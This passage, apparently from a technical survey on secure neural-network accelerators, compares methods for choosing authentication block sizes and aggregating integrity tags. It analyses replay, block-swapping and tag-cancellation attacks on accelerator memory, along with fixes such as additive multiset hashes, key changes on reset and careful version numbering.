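The first step caps the memory bandwidth at the cryptographic engine's rate, as described in the previous section. Timeloop then favours schedules that move less data. In the main experiments, the DRAM could supply 64 bytes per cycle, while a parallel AES engine handled about 1.5. Encryption was by far the tighter limit, even with separate engines for inputs, weights and outputs. This step only changes the bandwidth and energy figures that the search uses, so it works with other scheduling tools. The step also assumes that data transfer, decryption and computation overlap almost perfectly.

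SecureLoop's second step chooses the authentication blocks. It flattens each written tile into a line of values, row by row or column by column, and cuts the line into equal blocks. For every possible block size and both orientations, it adds up the tags and the redundant data that the next layer would have to read. Simulating each case would take too long, so SecureLoop counts the blocks with modular arithmetic.

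In their example, one layer writes a tile of 30 × 30 values and the next layer needs only the last 20 columns. Number the columns from 0 and cut the tile row by row into blocks of u values. Block k starts in column

s = uk mod 30

and it contains some of the needed data if

s ≥ max(11 − u, 0)

With u = 10, the starting columns repeat in the order 0, 10, 20. The threshold is 1, so the chip fetches only the blocks that start in columns 10 and 20. These are 60 of the 90 blocks, and they contain only values that the chip needs. With u = 20, the threshold is 0 and the chip must fetch all 45 blocks, including 300 values that it does not need. Because the starting columns repeat in a cycle, the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method for finding common divisors, can find the matching blocks without testing each one.

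The paper and the slides Lee and colleagues presented print this condition with min instead of max. With min, every block would count, even for u = 1, where the chip needs only 600 of the 900. The paper's graph matches the correct count, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone reimplementing the method would need to use max.

Among row-by-row blocks of up to 30 values, the best size was 10 values. Among column-by-column blocks, the best size was 300 values, because each block then covers ten complete columns and the chip needs only two blocks. With 8-byte tags, the two blocks need 16 bytes of tags instead of 480.

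The third step considers the layers together, since the best schedules for two neighbouring layers may have badly mismatched tiles. SecureLoop keeps the six best schedules for each layer. A 20-layer network then has 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion, so the tool uses simulated annealing, a partly random search:

1. Start with the best schedule for each layer and estimate the cost of the whole network.
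2. Pick a layer at random and try another of its six schedules.
3. Choose authentication blocks for the new combination and estimate the cost again.
4. Keep the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/t).
5. Lower t and repeat, for 1,000 rounds in all.

The temperature t starts high so that the search can accept some bad changes early and avoid settling too soon. On the image classifier MobileNetV2, keeping two schedules per layer instead of one improved speed by about 5%, and the gains levelled off at around six schedules.

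The search treats pooling, which shrinks a feature map, and the addition of a bypass connection as breaks in the network. Each needs a separate pass over the data, so SecureLoop assumes that the chip rehashes at these points anyway. Simpler operations such as ReLU do not create a break because the chip applies them while writing the output.

### SecureLoop's results

Lee and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated accelerator based on Eyeriss, with 14 × 12 arithmetic units, a 131 kB buffer and one parallel AES-GCM engine for each type of data. The baseline already included the first step but used one tag per tile. The table gives run times relative to the same chip without protection.

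| Network | One tag per tile | Chosen blocks | Chosen blocks and search across layers | Time saved over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (five convolutional layers) | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 3.5% |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.25 | 5.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 | 10.35 | 9.86 | 33.2% |

SecureLoop's headline speedup of up to 33.2% is a reduction in run time on one network, making that network about 1.5 times as fast. The energy-delay product, which is energy use multiplied by run time, fell by up to 50.2%. SecureLoop also removed between 37% and 94% of the extra memory traffic. MobileNetV2 benefited most because its many layers create many places where tiles can mismatch. Five runs of the random search gave similar results, between 9.76 and 9.99.

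MobileNetV2 still took nearly ten times as long as it did without protection. Choosing better blocks cannot make up for an encryption engine that is much too slow, so a designer facing a slowdown this large should check the engine's speed first.

Lee and colleagues tried buffers of 131, 32 and 16 kB to test how far a designer can shrink the buffer to make room for a faster engine. A smaller buffer forces the accelerator to use smaller tiles and usually to move more data. The unprotected chip had enough spare bandwidth for the extra traffic, and the chip with a pipelined engine lost little speed, but the chip with a parallel engine slowed noticeably. The comparison of area and speed that favoured small buffers with pipelined engines used only AlexNet, the network that protection slowed least, so a designer should repeat it with the intended workload. A small buffer also limits the size of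 any block that the chip must verify before use.

### Blocks with more than one dimension

SecureLoop cuts its blocks from a single line of values, which limits their shapes. *SquareLoop* (Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the S2Loop paper, allows a block to be a box with any number of rows, columns and channels. This gives about ten million options for the first layer of ResNet18 alone.

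They illustrate the benefit with a 12 × 12 feature map that one layer writes in 4 × 4 tiles and the next reads in 6 × 6 tiles. SecureLoop's best choice is a block of 2 × 4. Each of the four read tiles overlaps six blocks, so reading the whole map requires 24 tags and 48 redundant values. Blocks of 2 × 2 divide both tile sizes evenly, so they require 36 tags but no redundant values. The paper counts a tag as one value, which gives totals of 72 for the 2 × 4 blocks and 36 for the 2 × 2 blocks.

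A real tag is usually bigger than a value, which can change which block shape adds fewer bytes. With 8-byte tags and one-byte values, SecureLoop's blocks add 48 + 24 × 8 = 240 bytes, while the 2 × 2 blocks add 36 × 8 = 288 bytes. The 2 × 2 blocks add fewer bytes if both kinds of block also extend through several channels. With 16 channels, the redundant data grow to 768 bytes but the number of tags stays the same, so the totals become 960 bytes for SecureLoop's blocks and 288 bytes for the 2 × 2 blocks.

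SquareLoop also has a more realistic model of memory. SecureLoop models DRAM as delivering any bytes at full speed, but DRAM transfers data in fixed bursts, often of 64 bytes. A small tile scattered over many bursts therefore takes longer to load than a contiguous tile of the same size. SquareLoop tracks where the data sit in memory and counts the bursts. Strzeszynski and colleagues compared both tools with a detailed simulation of their own chip running one convolutional layer. In the simulation, authenticated encryption made the layer 7% slower. SecureLoop predicted no slowdown, whereas SquareLoop predicted one of about the right size. SquareLoop's run times were still about 7% too low, both with and without protection. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one layer.

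The best block size also depends on the number of encryption engines. SquareLoop assumes that a single engine must process each whole block, so most of the engines sit idle if a tile contains only a few large blocks. For one layer of MobileNetV3 running with 32 engines, blocks chosen for a single engine made the layer take 3.1 times as long as it did without protection, while blocks chosen for 32 engines removed almost all the overhead.

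SquareLoop first finds a good schedule for each layer, along with the block shapes that do not slow it down. It then looks for a shape that suits every layer using the same tensor. If there is none, it searches all the shapes for the best compromise. It then adds a rehash wherever one would save more time than it takes. The searches within and across layers took 16 to 97 minutes per network.

On an Eyeriss accelerator, SquareLoop's schedules ran ResNet18's layers 1.32 times as fast as SecureLoop's, by geometric mean. The paper also reports that searching across layers gave speedups of up to 1.08 times on ResNet18 and 1.82 times on MobileNetV3, but the baseline for these was a chip that rehashes after every layer rather than SecureLoop.

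### Block sizes from common divisors

The 2026 method of Xuan and colleagues avoids a search. In each dimension, it takes the lengths of the two tiles, l₁ and l₂, and the length of their overlap, o. The length of the block is then

b = gcd(l₁ − o, l₂ − o, o)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. In the 48 × 48 example, the first tiles of the two layers are 16 and 24 columns wide and overlap by 16, so b = gcd(0, 8, 16) = 8. They are 48 and 24 rows high and overlap by 24, so b = gcd(24, 0, 24) = 24. The result is the 24 × 8 block, the cheapest in the table. For SquareLoop's example, the method gives the same 2 × 2 block as SquareLoop.

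The formula prevents redundant reads, but it can produce very small blocks. If the second layer used tiles 15 columns wide instead of 24, the divisor would be gcd(1, 0, 15) = 1 and each block would be one column wide. A compiler can often avoid this by choosing a tile width of 16 instead of 15.

Halos are harder to avoid. Two 10-column tiles that share two columns give gcd(8, 8, 2) = 2, and the rows usually give the same result. A 2 × 2 block spanning 16 channels of one-byte values holds 64 bytes, so the overhead returns to 12.5%. With 128 channels, the block holds 512 bytes and the overhead drops to 1.6%. The method therefore works best in layers with many channels.

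Xuan and colleagues can tolerate small blocks because they then combine the tags into one per layer. They report performance only for the two techniques together, so the results do not show how much the common-divisor method contributes. In their earlier design, SeDA, they took the block size from SecureLoop's search instead.

### Reusing redundant data

Redundant data are wasted only if the chip discards them. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its calculation. In the 48 × 48 example with one tag per written tile, suppose the second layer processes the two left tiles first. Both need the first and second blocks. If the chip has 1,536 bytes of buffer space to keep those blocks, it needs to fetch only the third block for the two right tiles. It then reads every byte once, which avoids the 3,840 bytes of redundant reads.

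Obsidian tries seven block sizes, from 64 bytes to 4 kB in powers of two, for each promising schedule of a layer. It lists all the memory requests in order and marks each one as needed data, redundant data or a tag. If the accelerator will need redundant data before the buffer has to discard it, Obsidian counts that data as needed and deletes the later request. It then picks the block size that results in the fewest requests.

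Obsidian uses simulated annealing to narrow the combinations of layer schedules to 40 candidates, then tests those in a slower, cycle-by-cycle simulation. It also sets the rate of a circuit that hides changes in memory traffic from an observer.

Banerjee and colleagues report 29.1% less memory traffic on a cloud accelerator and 31.2% less on an edge accelerator, compared with a baseline that used 64-byte blocks and a barely optimised schedule. Removing all the tags from 64-byte blocks would save only 8/72, or 11%, of the traffic with 8-byte tags and 20% with 16-byte tags, so better schedules probably account for much of the improvement.

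The paper selects a block size for each layer separately and does not explain how to make two layers use the same blocks for a tensor they share. A designer would have to add that constraint or account for the overhead of rehashing.

### Which method to use

One tag per tile is enough when consecutive layers use the same tiles and there are no halos. If the tile sizes differ but have large common factors, the common-divisor method is quick and simple enough to build into a compiler. SecureLoop is more useful early in a chip's design, when the engine and buffer size are still undecided. SquareLoop is better for a nearly finished design with a known memory layout, especially if the network has many small layers. Obsidian's approach suits chips with large buffers, where data fetched for a tag check are likely to be useful later.

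A chip that shares its memory between different kinds of processor may need several block sizes at once. In *Unified Memory Protection with Multi-granular MAC and Integrity Tree for Heterogeneous Processors*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) vary the granularity of both the tags and the integrity tree. Together with earlier improvements to the tree, this cut execution time by 21.1% compared with a fixed granularity.

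SecureLoop, SquareLoop and Obsidian search for efficient schedules under a protection scheme that they assume is secure. None of them checks that a version number is unique or that an old block would fail verification. Their searches can also reorder the loops, which can change how many times the accelerator writes each partial sum. The designer therefore has to derive the version numbers again from the final schedule, including any rehashes the tool added.

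## Replacing many tags with one tag per layer

Well-chosen authentication blocks reduce the number of tags, but the chip still has to write the tags to off-chip memory and read them back. Seculator, whose version-number generator was described earlier, keeps no tags there. It combines the tags of a whole layer into a few running totals on the chip, then compares the totals after reading the data back. The design first appeared in the 2022 preprint, and Shrivastava and Sarangi published it in *Securator* (2023) with the same check and a slightly different name.

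### Running totals

The chip still computes a tag for every 64-byte block that it reads or writes:

T = SHA-256(P ‖ L ‖ F ‖ v ‖ I ‖ B)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces a 32-byte output. P is a secret identifier built into the chip, L is the layer, F is the feature map, v is the version number, I is the block's index within the map, and B is the data. Each field needs a fixed width because otherwise layer 1 with map 12 could produce the same hash input as layer 11 with map 2.

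The chip XORs each tag into a 32-byte register:

- MAC_W collects the tags of everything the layer writes, including partial sums.
- MAC_R collects the tags of the partial sums that the layer reads back.
- MAC_FR collects the tags of the finished outputs when the next layer reads them for the first time.

A layer reads back every partial sum it writes, and the next layer reads the finished values. Every block written should therefore come back once, which gives the condition

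MAC_W = MAC_FR ⊕ MAC_R

For the tags to match, the chip has to compute MAC_FR using the layer number and last version number of the layer that produced the data. The next layer needs its own MAC_W and MAC_R registers at the same time, so Shrivastava and Sarangi alternate between two pairs.

This removes the memory traffic for tags but not the hashing. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte block with its identifiers needs at least two passes of 64 steps each. A simple engine that performs one step per cycle would handle half a byte per cycle, and an accelerator that moves 16 bytes per cycle would need 32 such engines. The SHA-256 circuit in the Seculator synthesis occupies only 270 μm², about 7% of the area of the AES circuit, so a designer should check its speed before relying on that area figure.

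### A four-block example

Suppose a layer has four output blocks and takes its input channels in two groups. It writes each block once unfinished, under version number 1, and once finished, under version number 2. With tags shortened to four bits, the chip might compute these:

| Block | Tag of unfinished block | Tag of finished block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011 | 1010 |
| 2 | 0101 | 0111 |
| 3 | 1001 | 1100 |
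| 4 | 1110 | 0100 |
| XOR of all four | 0001 | 0101 |

MAC_W covers all eight writes, so it ends at 0001 ⊕ 0101 = 0100. The layer reads back the unfinished blocks during its second pass, which makes MAC_R 0001. The next layer reads the finished blocks, which makes MAC_FR 0101. XORing MAC_R and MAC_FR also gives 0100, so the check passes.

Now suppose an attacker puts back the unfinished version of block 3 before the next layer starts. The chip computes the tag of the old data with version number 2 and gets, say, 0110 instead of 1100. MAC_FR becomes 0101 ⊕ 1100 ⊕ 0110 = 1111, and 1111 ⊕ 0001 = 1110, which does not match MAC_W. With four-bit tags, one forgery in 16 would pass, but with 256-bit tags the chance is negligible.

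The attacker also has no old tag to restore, because the tags never reach off-chip memory. Even data from an earlier run with the same version number would fail verification, because MAC_W reflects only what the chip wrote in the current run.

### What the next layer has to read

The preprint's scheme requires each layer to read all the outputs of the previous layer at least once. Most layers do, but a 1 × 1 filter that moves two positions at a time skips every second row. Blocks that lie entirely in the skipped rows never enter MAC_FR, so the check fails even without tampering. The chip would have to fetch those blocks just to include them in the check.

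Bypass connections are another exception, because a layer's output may go unread for several layers. In the published version, Shrivastava and Sarangi relax the condition so that any layer that uses the output can verify it, but they keep the two alternating pairs of registers. If layer 4 is the first to read layer 1's output, layer 3 will already have overwritten layer 1's totals. A designer has to give such an output its own registers until some layer has read all of it.

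The chip also has to distinguish first reads from repeat reads. In the 48 × 48 feature map from the previous section, the second layer's tiles meet at column 24. A 64-byte block covering 4 rows and columns 16 to 31 spans two tiles, so the chip may fetch it twice. If the chip includes the block's tag in MAC_FR both times, the two copies cancel and the check fails.

In their 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues warn of false alarms like this when consecutive layers use different tiles. The chip can avoid them by counting each block only once, because Seculator's block index depends on the block's position in the feature map, not on the tile. Shrivastava and Sarangi state in both versions of their paper that a circuit for this is easy to derive from their version-number formula, but they omit it for lack of space.

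A designer could instead keep one bit per block to record whether the chip has read it. The largest feature map in VGG16 has 224 × 224 × 64 values. At four bytes each, they fill about 200,700 blocks, so the bits would take up 25 KB, or a tenth of the on-chip buffer in the Seculator simulation.

### Swapping blocks

XOR gives the same result in any order. This helps when two layers read data in different orders, but it is a weakness if the tags cover only the contents of the blocks. SeDA (Xuan et al.) describes a Re-Permutation Attack, in which the attacker rearranges the blocks of a layer. If the attacker swaps the finished blocks 2 and 3 in the example, the chip reads tag 1100 before tag 0111. MAC_FR is still 0101, so the check passes and the layer runs on misplaced data.

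The 2026 paper illustrates the attack by swapping two tiles, and describes them as decrypting correctly in the wrong places. In counter mode, the swapped tiles would decrypt to noise because the pad depends on the address, but the result is wrong either way.

The defence is to include each block's position in its tag. If an attacker moves a block, its tag changes, and so does the total. SeDA's tag covers the encrypted block, its address, the version number, the layer, the feature map and the block index. The 2026 design's tag covers the same fields except the feature map.

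This attack fails against Seculator because its formula, in both versions, already contains the layer, the feature map and the block index. SeDA could easily give the opposite impression, because it introduces the attack just after discussing Seculator's XOR of tags. SeDA also gives Seculator's block size as 32 bytes, but the blocks are 64 bytes and the tags are 32.

### Forged reads that cancel

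Accelerators often read the same input several times. For example, one of the loop orders shown earlier finishes each output tile on the chip before starting the next. With three output maps, the accelerator reads every input tile three times unless the buffer can hold all the input channels at that position.

Only the tag from the first of these reads goes into MAC_FR. To check the others, Seculator XORs the tags of all reads, including the first, into another register, MAC_IR. MAC_IR should be zero after an even number of reads, because the tags cancel, and equal to MAC_FR after an odd number.

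Suppose the next layer reads the four finished blocks three times. The attacker leaves the first read alone, then supplies the unfinished block 3 for the second and third reads. The contribution of block 3 to MAC_IR is

1100 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 0110 = 1100

The two wrong tags cancel, so MAC_IR ends at 0101, the same as MAC_FR. The main condition also holds because the first read was genuine. The chip has computed two of its three output maps from old data, and the checks have not detected it. Every version number was correct, and the attacker does not need the key or any tag's value.

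The attack works equally well with altered data, as long as the attacker supplies the same altered block both times. It fails if there are only two reads, because nothing cancels the forged tag. With three or more reads, the attacker can forge every read after the first if the total is odd, and all but one of those if it is even.

Neither version of the paper discusses this attack, which follows from the published check. The 2023 version keeps the same tag formula and the same test for odd and even reads, so it has the same weakness. Its security analysis argues that the block-level condition extends to a whole layer regardless of access order, but the attack does not depend on access order.

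The test can also raise false alarms, because it relies on the chip reading every block equally often. The chip may read a block in a halo four times and its neighbours three times. MAC_IR then lacks that block's tag and equals neither zero nor MAC_FR.

### Weights without a reference

A feature map has a MAC_W total from the layer that wrote it. Weights come from the user, so no earlier layer has produced a total for them. Shrivastava and Sarangi give weights version number 1 and treat them like other read-only data, but they don't specify a value that the first read must match.

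Without a reference, the chip compares the weights only with themselves. If it reads them once, MAC_FR and MAC_IR hold the same tags even if an attacker has changed every weight. The published version suggests encrypting the weights under a session key and cites GuardNN for the method, but encryption alone does not detect changes.

The chip can solve this by computing a total for each layer's weights when it imports them over an authenticated channel. VGG16 has 16 layers with weights, so the totals would occupy 512 bytes. The user cannot compute the totals in advance because the tag formula includes the chip's secret identifier. The network's first input also needs a total, for the same reason.

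### Offline memory checking

Seculator's check resembles a much older method, offline memory checking. *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* distinguishes offline checkers, which report a fault only after a long sequence of operations, from online checkers, which report it as soon as it occurs. Blum and colleagues introduced both kinds in 1991. In *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (2003), Clarke, Devadas and colleagues made offline checkers secure against a deliberate attacker and used them in a processor called AEGIS.

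Their checker keeps a timer and two running totals on the chip:

1. To write a value, it stores the value with the current time and adds a hash of the address, value and time to the write total.
2. To read a value, it adds a hash of what it finds to the read total. If necessary, it moves the timer past the time it found.
3. After every read, it writes the value back with the new time.
4. At the end, it reads every address once more and compares the totals.

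The times prevent the memory from returning a value too early and an old one later. Step 3 ensures that each item written comes back exactly once, no matter how often the program reads an address.

Seculator follows the same pattern for partial sums, because the chip reads each one, adds to it and writes a new one. But it does not write inputs back after reading them, which saves a write for every read. The second and later reads of an input therefore have no matching write, and this makes the cancellation attack possible.

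Offline checking also avoids the logarithmic overhead that Boyle and colleagues proved online checkers need. An offline checker may return wrong values for a while, so it needs only a fixed amount of extra work per operation and one final pass through memory.

### Sets and multisets

A multiset is a collection in which an item can appear more than once. Clarke and colleagues looked for ways to hash multisets regardless of order, and found that the right operation depends on whether items repeat.

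XOR can securely compare a set, which has no repeated items, with any other collection if the chip also counts the items. Without the count, a collection containing only A has the same total as one containing A, B and B. In Seculator's main condition, every block has a unique combination of layer, map, version number and index, and the schedule fixes the number of reads. Both sides are therefore sets of known size, so XOR is adequate.

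Shrivastava and Sarangi justify the XOR by citing a 1995 proof by Bellare and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues obtain the main result of that proof as the special case in which both collections are sets, so the proof covers the main condition but not repeated reads of the same input.

For three reads of a block with tag t, the correct collection is t, t, t. The attacker's collection is t, f, f, where f is the tag of the forged block. Both contain three items, so a count would not help. Clarke and colleagues use addition modulo a large number for collections with repeats. In the example, 1100 is 12 and 0110 is 6, and the sums modulo 16 are:

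- correct reads: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, which leaves 4
- forged reads: 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, which leaves 8

The totals differ, so the chip detects the forgery. A designer can repair Seculator by using 256-bit addition for repeated reads. The chip would add up the tags from the first reads, multiply that sum by the number of reads, and compare the result with the sum of the tags from all reads. If the chip reads some blocks more often than others, it has to multiply each block's first tag by that block's number of reads, which it can take from the schedule.

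If every pass covers each block exactly once, the chip can keep using XOR to combine tags. It should compare the total of each pass with MAC_FR, then clear the register before the next pass. Each total then includes only one tag per block, and forged tags from different passes cannot cancel each other out.

Clarke and colleagues chose addition for their own checker because its timer depends partly on times read from memory. An attacker can lower a stored time and make the checker write the same item twice. In the original offline checker, the timer went up with every write and did not depend on the memory, so no item was written twice. Seculator's version numbers also come from the chip, so they do not cause repeats among the items written.

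### Layer tags and model tags

SeDA and its 2026 successor combine tags at several levels. The table uses VGG16 with one-byte weights, 8-byte tags and 512-byte blocks:

| Level | Number of tags for the weights | Size | Where the designs store them | When the chip has a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | About 270,000 | 2.2 MB | Off-chip memory | After reading the block |
| Tile (2026 design only) | Depends on the schedule | Depends on the schedule | Either | After reading the tile |
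| Layer | 16 | 128 bytes | Either | After reading all the layer's weights |
| Model | 1 | 8 bytes | On the chip | At the end of inference |

A layer tag is the XOR of the layer's block tags. The model tag covers the weights of the whole network and gives the chip a reference to check them against, which Seculator lacks. It does not cover features, which change with every input and still need layer or block tags.

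Peng and colleagues use the same operation on a smaller scale in SecNPU. Their processor computes tags for eight 64-byte blocks and XORs them into one tag for all 512 bytes, to suit the accelerator's larger transfers.

When Xuan and colleagues tested SeDA, they stored the layer tags in off-chip memory to make the comparison with other designs fair. An attacker can then read the tags and, because they are built with XOR, may be able to combine them to forge another. Suppose each tag covers two blocks, and the chip produces tags for the pairs (A₁, B₁), (A₁, B₂) and (A₂, B₁) under the same version number. The XOR of these three tags is a valid tag for (A₂, B₂), a pair the chip never wrote.

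Unique version numbers prevent this because the chip then produces only one layer tag for each version of a layer's data. They also stop an attacker from restoring a whole old layer together with its old layer tag. For extra protection, Clarke and colleagues recommend encrypting the total or masking it with a value that never repeats. Either would take little work with so few layer tags. Seculator needs neither because its totals stay on the chip.

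Xuan and colleagues' algorithm adds each block to the layer tag once, and they do not explain how the tag protects inputs that the accelerator reads several times. If the chip checks only the first read, an attacker can change the data before the second read. If it XORs the tags of every read, forged tags can cancel as they do in Seculator. Here too, a designer should add the tags instead of XORing them, or check each pass separately.

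### What happens before a late check fails

With one tag for the whole layer, the chip cannot check the data until it has used nearly all of it, whereas a tag for every block lets the chip reject a forged block before using it.

Suppose an attacker alters a partial sum in layer 1. The chip adds to the forged value, writes the result with a correct tag, and starts layer 2. It cannot finish checking layer 1 until layer 2 has read all of its input. By then, the chip may have written much of layer 2's output, also with correct tags. When the check fails, the chip has to discard everything that could depend on the forged value.

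The chip may also be unable to repeat the work. If features alternate between two buffers, as in the MGX example, layer 2 writes its output over the network's original input, so the user has to send the input again. A layer tag also does not identify the faulty block, so the chip cannot just fetch that block again after a random memory error. Seculator reboots the system when a check fails. The FPGA prototype in the 2023 paper has no way to raise an alarm.

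No layer follows the last one to read its output, so the chip has to read the whole output back from memory to complete the check. With a model tag, the check finishes even later, after every layer has run on unverified weights.

Releasing an output too early can reveal secrets as well as give a wrong answer. Suppose a company supplies secret weights, and a customer who controls the memory can choose inputs and see outputs. A layer computes

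y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The customer sets x₁ to 3 and flips the lowest bit of the encrypted weight w₁, which flips the same bit of the weight itself. This raises w₁ by 1 and y by 3 if the bit was 0, and lowers them by the same amounts if it was 1. The customer can therefore learn the bit by comparing y with its value from an untampered run, and can repeat this for other weights. If the chip withholds y until the check has passed, the customer sees the same failure whether the bit was 0 or 1.

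The chip should therefore hold each output until every check that output depends on has passed, including those on earlier layers. This is easy for an image classifier, since 1,000 four-byte scores take only 4 KB. For a larger output, the chip can encrypt the result under a fresh key and release the key only after the checks pass. A chip that signs its results, as GuardNN does, should delay the signature too.

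Generating each token in a language model normally takes one pass through all the weights, so a chip using a model tag could complete a check for every token and hold the token until the check finishes. The wait would be short, because the last weights arrive just before the token is ready. If the check fails, the chip also has to discard the key-value cache entries from that pass, or later tokens will depend on them.

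Holding the output until it is verified is harder when the result has a deadline, as in a car's control system. If verification fails at the end of inference, the system has no time to run the network again. Block tags let the chip stop earlier, but the system still needs a safe action to take when no verified result arrives.

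## Checking whether replay protection holds

An accelerator that works out its own version numbers has nothing to compare them with. If a counter goes back, or the chip makes a write that the formula doesn't count, an old block can pass verification without any alarm. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking three questions about each kind of data in off-chip memory:

- Which older copies from the same address, made under the current key, could an attacker hold?
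- Who supplies the version number that the chip uses to check a read?
- When does anyone notice a mismatch, and what has the chip done by then?

### The same freshness as an integrity tree

As shown earlier, MGX gives the same freshness as an integrity tree if its derived numbers are correct and never repeat. A tree's counter goes up every time the chip writes the block, but a derived number changes only when the schedule requires it. Suppose an error makes the chip run layer 2 of the three-layer example twice for the first input. A tree's counter for that buffer might go from 7 to 8, then 9, while MGX uses 259 both times. Most of the weak cases below involve a write outside the schedule or a counter with the wrong value.

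Read-only weights are the easiest case. The chip writes them once, under version number 1, so an attacker who copies them and later puts the copy back changes nothing. If the user loads a second model, the version number becomes 2 and the first model's blocks fail the integrity check.

A version number does not show whether the data are what the user wanted. A host can save the encrypted message that carried an old model and resend it later, and the chip may import that model under a new version number. In GuardNN, Hua and colleagues have the chip hash the weights and inputs on import and sign the hashes together with the result, so the user can detect the substitution. Numbering the messages would let the chip reject the repeated message without relying on the user to notice.

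The table answers the first two questions for MGX, where the chip supplies every number:

| Data | Older copies under the current key | Number the chip expects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, inference | None for the loaded model | CTR_W |
| Weights, training | Weights from every earlier update | CTR_W |
| Inputs | Earlier inputs, and features that used the same buffer | CTR_I with identifier 1 |
| Features | Other layers' outputs in the same buffer, and outputs for earlier inputs | CTR_I with the producing layer's identifier |
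| Partial sums | The same tile after each earlier pass | CTR_I with the latest pass's identifier |
| Gradients | Gradients from earlier iterations, and features if they share memory | The matching features' number |

### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer can check the numbers by following each address through the run:

1. Take the final schedule and list every write with its address range, version number and key. Include imports, partial sums and any rehashing.
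2. Sort the list by address. If a number appears twice for one address under one key, the design fails.
3. For each read, find the latest earlier write to that address and compare the numbers.
4. List every event that can change a counter, a key or the use of a buffer outside the schedule, such as a reset or a retry. Insert each one at the worst possible moment and repeat steps 2 and 3.

A simulator can also attack the design directly by saving every version of each block and replaying each older version before every read. A block with ten versions, each read once, needs only 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 attempts, so exhaustive testing of a small network is practical.

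The answer to the third question depends on the design:

| Design | Who supplies the number for reads | When stale data come to light |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, with a tag per block | Chip | Before the chip uses the block |
| SILK | Chip | Before results leave the chip |
| TNPU | Application in an enclave | Before use, unless the application also supplies the old number |
| GuardNN, with integrity protection on | Host | Before use, unless the host also supplies the old number |
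| Seculator | Chip | After a later layer has read the data |

The reviewer should also ask how many attempts an attacker gets. *SILK* uses 32-bit checks for features and the key-value cache, and a trusted counter locks a key after 64 failures. This limits the chance that a forged block enters a computation to about 64 / 2³², or 1 in 67 million. *SILK* still holds back results until they pass a stronger check. An attacker can trigger the lock to stop the service, but *SILK* does not try to prevent denial of service.

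### Resets and lost power

Suppose a fault restarts the control unit after the first input. The restart clears CTR_I but leaves the memory key in place. The next input is number 1 again, so layer 2 again writes to address 4096 under 259. A block that the attacker saved before the restart now passes the integrity check, and the chip also reuses its encryption pads.

The chip must therefore change the key whenever it clears its counters. The initialisation commands in MGX and GuardNN set new keys, but a reviewer should look for resets that bypass these commands, such as a watchdog timer that restarts a stuck control unit.

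The new key must also differ from all earlier ones. Seculator makes its key by joining a secret identifier to a random number. If that number had only 32 bits, an attacker who restarted the chip once a second would have an even chance of causing a repeat after about 77,000 restarts, or 21 hours. A 128-bit random number makes this impractical.

Replay protection is harder with sleep modes. A device may cut power to the accelerator between uses while the DRAM keeps its contents, so the chip saves its counters in DRAM with a tag. An attacker can copy the saved counters and the rest of memory on Monday and put everything back on Wednesday. Every tag matches because all the data are genuine, and the accelerator resumes from Monday's state.

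The chip can prevent this by choosing a new key when it wakes and reloading the weights, or by keeping a counter in storage that survives a power cut. Flash memory wears out if the chip updates it for every input, but the chip can reserve counter values in batches. For example, it stores a limit of 1,000,000 and uses the values below it, then stores 2,000,000 before going further. After a power cut, it continues from the stored limit. This wastes at most a million values per restart, and a 56-bit input counter has enough for about 72 billion restarts.

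*SILK* has a similar problem while the chip is running. Its on-chip table holds records for 1,024 data streams, and each record contains a count and the state of the stream's authentication chain. When the table is full, the chip encrypts the least active records and moves them to off-chip memory. If an attacker returns an old copy of a record, a trusted directory rejects it. The table takes up 44 KiB, far more than the two registers in MGX, because the streams grow separately.

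### Retried layers and restored checkpoints

A retry is harmless if the chip repeats the same arithmetic on the same data, because the second write is identical to the first. It can be dangerous if the first attempt went wrong, because the two writes can then differ.

Suppose a chip protects features with block tags but checks all the weights with one late tag. An attacker alters a weight in layer 2. The chip computes a wrong output and writes it under 259 with valid block tags before the weight check fails. It then reloads the weights and runs layer 2 again, also under 259. The attacker can now replace a block of the new output with the wrong block from the first run, along with its tag, and it will pass the check when layer 3 reads it.

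GuardNN handles a completed retry correctly, because its feature counter goes up after every Forward instruction that writes features, including a repeated one. An instruction that stops halfway may already have written some blocks, so the chip must advance the counter in that case too. *SILK* avoids the problem by holding a layer's writes on the chip until the data they depend on have passed full authentication, and discarding them if the check fails.

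Training runs often restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. For example, a run might fail at iteration 150 and restart from a checkpoint saved at iteration 100. If the software also sets CTR_I back to 100, the next iteration writes its features under the same version numbers as the original iteration 101, but probably with different training examples. Copies of features from the abandoned run then become valid again.

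The chip should not roll back its own counters when it imports a checkpoint. The training software can number the next iteration 101 while the chip numbers it 151, and the imported weights get a new value of CTR_W. A host could still supply the checkpoint from iteration 60 instead of the one from iteration 100. To detect this, the user has to keep a hash of the latest checkpoint and compare it with the hash of what the chip imported.

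### Reused buffers

Hua and colleagues' rule that a gradient shares its features' version number is safe only while the two have separate addresses. A compiler that is short of memory could easily put them at the same address.

In the seventh iteration of the earlier example, layer 3 reads the features from layer 2 under version number 1795 and then writes their gradient under the same number. The gradient has the same shape as the features, so the compiler may naturally reuse their buffer for it once layer 3 has finished with them. If it does, the chip writes to the same address twice under one version number. An attacker can then replace the gradient with the old features, and layer 2 will use them as the gradient and update its weights wrongly. Adding one bit to the version number, set for gradients, prevents this.

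TNPU needs a similar rule because it counts writes separately for each tensor. In one example from Lee and colleagues, four tensors in the same network have version numbers 2, 6, 12 and 1. If the application frees the tensor at number 12 and gives its memory to a new tensor whose count starts at 0, the new tensor's writes repeat the old tensor's version numbers from 1 to 12.

TNPU's tag covers the data, the address and the version number, but not the tensor's identity, so the old tensor's blocks would pass the integrity check. The application can avoid this by starting the new tensor's count at 12, so that its first write is number 13. It could also use a single counter for all move-outs, as GuardNN does for features within each input, but that counter would reach its limit sooner.

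### Several users on one chip
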